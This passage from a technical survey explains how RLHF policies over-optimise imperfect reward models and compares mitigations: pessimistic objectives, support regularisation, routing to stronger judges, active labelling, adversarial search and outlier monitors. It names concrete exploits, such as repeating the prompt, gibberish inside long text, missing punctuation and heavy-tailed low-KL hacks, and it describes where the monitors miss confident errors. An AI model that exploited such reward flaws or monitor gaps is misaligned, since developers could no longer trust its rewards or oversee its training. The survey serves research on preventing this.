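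M adds up the embeddings of single responses, while H uses the differences within pairs, so M overstates how well the data test features that both responses in a pair share. Subtracting the references in g should remove much of this shared information, because the references answer the same prompts.

The researchers first tested the method with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a proxy and policy of 7 billion parameters each. Ordinary PPO over-optimised on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small. They then trained reward models on human preferences and used both GPT-4 and human labellers to compare the resulting policies, because GPT-4's judgements depended on the order of the responses. The table gives AdvPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

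| Opponent | Anthropic's dialogues | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.0 | 57.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Separate penalties, same kind of uncertainty estimate | 11.5 | 37.0 |
| Separate penalties, ensemble of three smaller models | 12.5 | 57.0 |
| Separate penalties, ensemble of five adapters | 46.5 | 68.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 6.0 | 57.0 |

AdvPO beats every method it is compared with, but much of its lead over PPO on TL;DR comes from the reference responses. When PPO also uses them, the lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. The rounding of the percentages suggests about 100 comparisons on TL;DR and 200 on the dialogues. If so, AdvPO's lead over PPO with references is less than two standard errors on both.

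The table does not isolate the benefit of being less pessimistic, because it does not compare AdvPO without references directly with the separate penalties. On TL;DR, AdvPO without references lost to the full method by 57 points, while the separate penalties lost to it by 37. On the dialogues the order was reversed, so this indirect comparison gives no clear winner.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

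AdvPO works out a new worst-case head as the policy changes. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead fine-tune the whole reward model once, before the policy is trained. Their method, PET, minimises

average reward of the best-of-n responses − average reward of reference responses + β × preference loss

At each step, a fine-tuned language model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the current reward model scores them. Training then lowers the reward of the highest-scoring response relative to a reference response. This adds little to the preference loss unless the preference data support the high score, in which case the increase in loss keeps the score high.

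*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) had proposed a similar contest between a policy and an adversarial reward model that must still fit the preference data, but with a KL penalty on the policy. Xu and colleagues drop the penalty and use best-of-n as the policy. This simplifies the contest, because no selection rule can achieve a higher average reward under a reward model than selecting by that model's own scores.

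The PET experiments used TL;DR and 1-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the PPO policy's summary over a human-written one, with the policy's KL divergence in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruins the policy, while training against the pessimistic one does not. This is strong evidence that PET removes errors that PPO would exploit. But its best policy is only 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so on this task PET can replace the penalty but does not clearly improve on it. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

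PET also improved best-of-n sampling. With 16 responses per prompt, the win rate against human summaries was 38.2% with the pessimistic reward model and 28.4% with the ordinary one. With 128 responses, the rates were 36.8% and 34.2%. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising between 16 and 128 responses, so over-optimisation cannot explain the gap at small n. PET also trains the reward model on responses from the initial policy, and this extra training may account for part of the gain.

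### Keeping the policy to familiar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to keep the policy's outputs similar to the reward model's training data. Their reward model has a second head that predicts the next token in the responses from that data. A token counts as supported if this head gives it a probability above zero. Since a softmax never outputs zero, any implementation needs a small cut-off.

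PPO normally trains a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. The new method, BSPO, lowers the value model's target to the minimum possible value after an unsupported token and leaves the targets for supported tokens unchanged, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

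To test whether support matters, they compared responses generated during training with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained an unsupported one. Part of the difference may have other causes, because unsupported tokens became more common as training went on and a longer response has more chances to contain one.

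In the main experiment, a gold model built on Llama 3 8B labelled 30,000 pairs to train proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that caps the proxy reward, and four-member ensembles using the minimum or variance rule. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward did not fall. Most of the other methods, including the ensembles, over-optimised, even though a gold model supplied the labels, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

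A response can be unlike the training data even when each of its tokens is familiar. A policy can pad an answer with ordinary sentences or turn everything into a list without using an improbable token, so BSPO probably offers little protection against a reward model's bias toward length or lists. Dai and colleagues also note that a prompt unlike the training data may have no supported response.

### Giving uncertain responses less weight in GRPO

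GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt and trains on each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Pan and colleagues point out that one unreliable score can distort the advantages of the whole group. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, a wordy answer full of buzzwords gets 20, and the mean of the four rewards is 9. The wordy answer's advantage is +1.66 and the good answer's is −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely.

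Their method, UARM, takes the width of each response's conformal interval as a measure of noise in its reward. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate S of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

S / (S + noise variance of this response) × (reward − group mean) / √S

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the wordy answer and 1 for the other three. The average noise variance is about 26, the group's variance is about 44, and S is about 18. The wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage becomes −0.22, slightly worse than before. This is because the formula still uses the ordinary mean of 9, which the unreliable score has inflated. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain scores would address this directly.

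The method may also overstate the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64 to get a standard deviation, but for a bell curve that width is about 3.3 standard deviations, so the estimated noise variance is four times too large. The intervals also include real disagreement among raters, so UARM would lower the reward for a poem that divides opinion as well as for a response the reward model cannot score reliably.

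Pan and colleagues leave the training of policies to future work, so their results do not show whether the new advantage reduces over-optimisation.

### What caution costs

A conservative objective lowers the reward of good but unusual responses along with the bad ones. Suppose an ensemble has five members whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar responses and 1 on unfamiliar ones. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true reward. Using that score as the reward therefore lowers it by an average of 0.23 points for a familiar response and 1.16 for an unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar response has to be 0.93 points better to receive the same reward.

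Adding more members makes this worse. With 50 members, the lowest score lies about 2.25 standard deviations below the true reward, and the original answer would need to be 1.8 points better. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

UARM can lose useful information in a different way. If the standard deviation of the wordy answer's noise were 14 instead of 10, the average noise variance would exceed the group's variance. S would then be almost zero, and so would all four advantages. The policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt, even about the three responses whose scores were reliable.

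In experiments by Xu and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model, which was already cautious, lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The policy trained without the penalty had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, far beyond what an ordinary KL penalty would allow, so distance from the reference policy does not by itself indicate low quality. Still, on this task, the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well at a divergence of only 9.2.

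### When a KL penalty alone fails

A KL penalty can also be too lenient. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward could start to fall at smaller KL divergences than BSPO reached without a drop in gold reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases even a tiny KL divergence offers no protection. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether a small KL divergence protects depends on how quickly very large errors become rare under the reference policy. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

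If the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for large t, an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million responses. A policy could produce such responses once in 1,000 times and otherwise behave like the reference policy. This would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. With errors above a million, one such response in 100,000 is enough for at least the same gain, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the average true quality stays almost the same.

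Exploiting a light-tailed error in the same way requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), making errors above 10,000 occur in one response in 1,000 would take about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high. They accept that independence probably fails in practice. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, for example, the gold reward fell as optimisation continued.

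The heavy-tail result shows that harmful policies with a low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. PPO would first have to sample one of the extremely rare responses with enormous scores. A bounded reward rules out the problem, because no response can then contribute an enormous score.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also used a gradient-based search to find strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less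 than 0.03 points.

These tests make the extreme failure look unlikely for the two models, though they measured the distribution of rewards rather than errors. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million responses, which best-of-n or a long PPO run can reach. A light tail also does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, in which the policy gradually moves towards responses that the reward model moderately overrates.

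## Finding unreliable scores and getting better labels for them

Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain makes the policy more cautious, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which scores to replace with the verdict of a stronger judge or a person. Other methods search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, or check for them while the policy trains.

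### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A language-model judge that reasons before giving its verdict is often more accurate than a reward model, but much slower. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore use the judge only for pairs on which the reward model is uncertain.

Their reward model takes both responses as input and outputs the difference in reward, so the undetermined constant C(x) does not arise. The uncertainty estimate is a variant of the Bayesian last layer:

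1. The network turns its last activation h into features φ(h), each the cosine of a random weighted sum of h's entries.
2. A linear head on these features gives the reward difference g.
3. After training, one more pass through the preference pairs builds a matrix H, this time including the factor p(1 − p) for each pair.
4. The uncertainty is u = √(1 + λ φᵀH⁻¹φ), and the final prediction is g/u.

The cosine features are meant to make u large for pairs far from the training data, because the features of such pairs are unlike those of any training pair. The researchers also limit how much the network's layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs, so that very different texts are less likely to produce the same activation.

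If the reward model's uncertainty, u, is above a threshold for a pair, DeepSeek-R1 judges that pair instead. The researchers trained the reward model on 6,766 preference pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows the accuracy when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain pairs and when it judged the same number of random pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
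|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the same number of calls takes more time. On RewardBench, with 9.2% of pairs sent to the judge, evaluation took 245 seconds when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 208 seconds when they were chosen at random. But random routing had to send 42.5% of pairs and took 541 seconds to reach about the same accuracy, so choosing by uncertainty was still much faster.

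The benefit for a trained policy is less clear. Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs, and trained the policy on each response's average reward difference from the other three. With 18.3% of pairs sent to the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% without a judge. These gaps are small and reported without error bars. In another run, sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than using no judge.

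Noise could explain that result, but so could the way the method converts verdicts into rewards. The method treats every win as near-certain, however narrow. If "near-certain" means 99%, each win is worth 4.6 reward points, and a few routed pairs can dominate the average.

If comparing a pair cost $0.0001 with the reward model and $0.01 with the judge (both prices are invented), the policy run's roughly 117,000 pairs would cost $12 with the reward model alone and $1,170 with the judge alone. Routing 18.3% of them to the judge would cost about $225 in total, or $332 if judging uncertain pairs cost 50% more. When the judge is much more expensive than the reward model, the total depends almost entirely on the share of pairs sent to the judge.

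### Choosing which pairs people should label

Routing uses each of the judge's verdicts only once, so Xu and colleagues suggest also adding them to the reward model's training data as new labels. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead of a judge. Active learning means repeatedly choosing pairs, labelling them and retraining, with the aim of getting an accurate reward model from fewer labels.

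The simplest rule picks pairs with a predicted preference close to 50%, but this can select noise. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a pair of poems a 50% preference, because people's tastes differ. On a pair of legal essays, half the members predict 10% and the other half 90%. Both averages are 50%, but only the essay label would show which members are wrong. A better rule measures the information that a label is expected to provide:

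information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0.47 bits for 10% or 90%. The poems therefore score 0 and the essays 0.53.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because developers usually send pairs out for labelling in batches, and the most uncertain pairs in a batch can be nearly identical. Suppose a Bayesian last layer has an uncertainty of 1 along one axis of its embedding and 0.91 along another. The pool contains 100 near-identical pairs that differ along the first axis and 100 that differ along the second. Choosing the 100 most uncertain pairs selects only the first group, and labelling them lowers the first uncertainty to 0.10 but leaves the second at 0.91. Labelling 50 pairs from each group lowers both to 0.14.

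A developer can avoid this by updating H after choosing each pair and then recalculating the uncertainties. If H leaves out the factor p(1 − p), it doesn't depend on the labels, so the developer can choose a whole batch before anyone has labelled it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists related strategies, including density-aware selection and selection based on how redundant the responses are. Density-aware selection usually favours examples typical of the pool over outliers.

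It also matters who labels the pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a reliability β. Usually, the annotator prefers response A with probability p = σ(β × reward difference). With a true difference of 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A label carries β²p(1 − p) of information about the reward difference, so in this example a label from the first annotator is about seven times as informative as one from the second. According to the review, many selection rules rely on local approximations to the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

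Evidence that active learning saves labels is mixed. In an early experiment, Gleave and Irving found no advantage over random selection. Two later attempts, by Melo and colleagues and by Dwaracherla and colleagues (both 2024), used ensembles of small heads on a pretrained language model, according to *RewardUQ*. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee on the number of labels needed that depends on the particular problem rather than the worst case, and claims it is the first such guarantee for this task.

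The largest saving comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Its datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Its two new rules favour pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality rather than a small one, because earlier work had found that large-gap pairs are good for fine-tuning.

The best pairs to label depend on what the labels are for. If the reward model correctly predicts a reward difference of 3, the label will match its prediction 95% of the time, so the reward model learns little from it. But the same pair gives a policy a clear example of a good and a bad answer.

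Active learning may also save less labeling when the annotators are real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on simulated control tasks rather than language, mostly with artificial labels from a single consistent source. With crowd-sourced human labels, no active method beat the version of itself that chose queries at random. The paper leaves the case of several annotators to future work.

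### Training a policy to find the reward model's mistakes

Active learning usually chooses among existing responses, which may not include those a policy would later exploit. Bukharin and colleagues instead generate responses with the adversarial policy from their disagreement test. This policy produces responses that a target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low.

The researchers keep only responses with unusually high disagreement. They pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as preferred. This takes no human labelling. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike.

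They also attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of the first RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial response and an outside judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, according to each judge.

| Target | A weakness found | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100 | 99 | 99 |
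| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish inside a long text | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79 | 76 | 82 |

People judged that responses from an ordinary over-optimised policy succeeded only 18 to 24% of the time. The weaknesses also carried over poorly from one reward model to another, partly because the search is designed to look for responses that the second model already scores low.

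Retraining made policies more stable. In tests with human preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so most of the improvement would have been missed using that benchmark alone.

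The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. A simpler method adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts to the training data. It was competitive with the full procedure, but training with it was less stable.

### Watching for outliers during training

A developer can also monitor the policy while it trains. One warning sign is falling agreement between several reward models. *InfoRM* (2024) and its successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), instead look for unusual responses in the internal space of a single reward model.

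InfoRM replaces the last activation with a noisy vector s and calculates the reward from that. Its loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + β × KL(distribution of s, standard bell curve)

The KL term penalizes information that s carries about the response, so training tends to discard details that don't help predict the preference labels. This is the idea behind an information bottleneck.

The original version grouped the optimised policy's responses into clusters. It measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from before training, multiplied that distance by the cluster's size, and added up the results. This total grows with the number of responses sampled, so it has no natural threshold for an alarm.

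Miao and colleagues instead calculate the Mahalanobis distance of each response:

d = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s for responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. The distance is measured from these responses rather than from the reward model's training data, though the two are often similar.

Suppose s has two independent entries with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at (2, 0) has a distance of 2, while one at (0, 1) has a distance of 10, although it is closer to the centre in ordinary distance. If earlier responses follow a bell curve, the chance of a distance of d or more in two dimensions is e^(−d²/2), which is 14% for the first response and practically zero for the second. The monitor flags a response if this chance is below a cut-off such as 1%, and tracks the share of flagged responses over time.

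The researchers checked what the outliers were by giving GPT-4 a list of known signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay much further from the centre than other responses. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations were not a reliable sign of hacking, so developers cannot simply add this monitor to an existing reward model.

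The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate also fell late in training. Miao and colleagues propose using the alarm to stop training early, but they don't report in their main results how many steps of warning it gives or how often it goes off wrongly. If the bell curve fits, the 1% cut-off implies one false alarm per 100 ordinary responses. The real rate may be higher, because the researchers first remove the most unusual earlier responses to make the curve fit better, and those responses would trigger the alarm.

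The distance can also serve as a penalty during training. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, a policy trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% and lost 37.8% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and identified the hacked responses, so the evaluation could miss any kind of hacking that GPT-4 doesn't recognise.

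### Confident errors and human spot checks

All these methods can miss a response when the reward model scores it too high and the estimated uncertainty is low. Routing leaves the score unchanged, and active learning does not prioritize the response for labeling. Adversarial search misses it if the second reward model also overrates it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. An outlier monitor misses it if the response's internal representation resembles that of an ordinary response.

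The results on RM-Bench suggest that when style misleads, the reward model is often wrong without being especially uncertain. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the easy pairs from 87.2% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% the judge reached alone. On the hard pairs, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3%, while the judge alone reached 78.9%. Routing therefore achieved 94% of the gain from using the judge for every pair on the easy pairs, but only 60% on the hard ones.

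People can find some of these errors by checking a random sample of responses with high scores and low uncertainty. If 5% of such responses are bad and checkers always recognise them, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding no errors in 300 checks would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Developers need to repeat the checks during training, because optimisation can make a rare error common.

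Using another language model instead of people to check scores can leave errors unnoticed. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, people confirmed 83% of the adversarial attacks they checked, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Part of this gap may come from the strict test, which required the language-model judges to choose the same response in both orders. Bukharin and colleagues also warn that adversarial responses may fool these judges. Convincing but false answers can fool people too, so human checkers need time and sources to verify claims.
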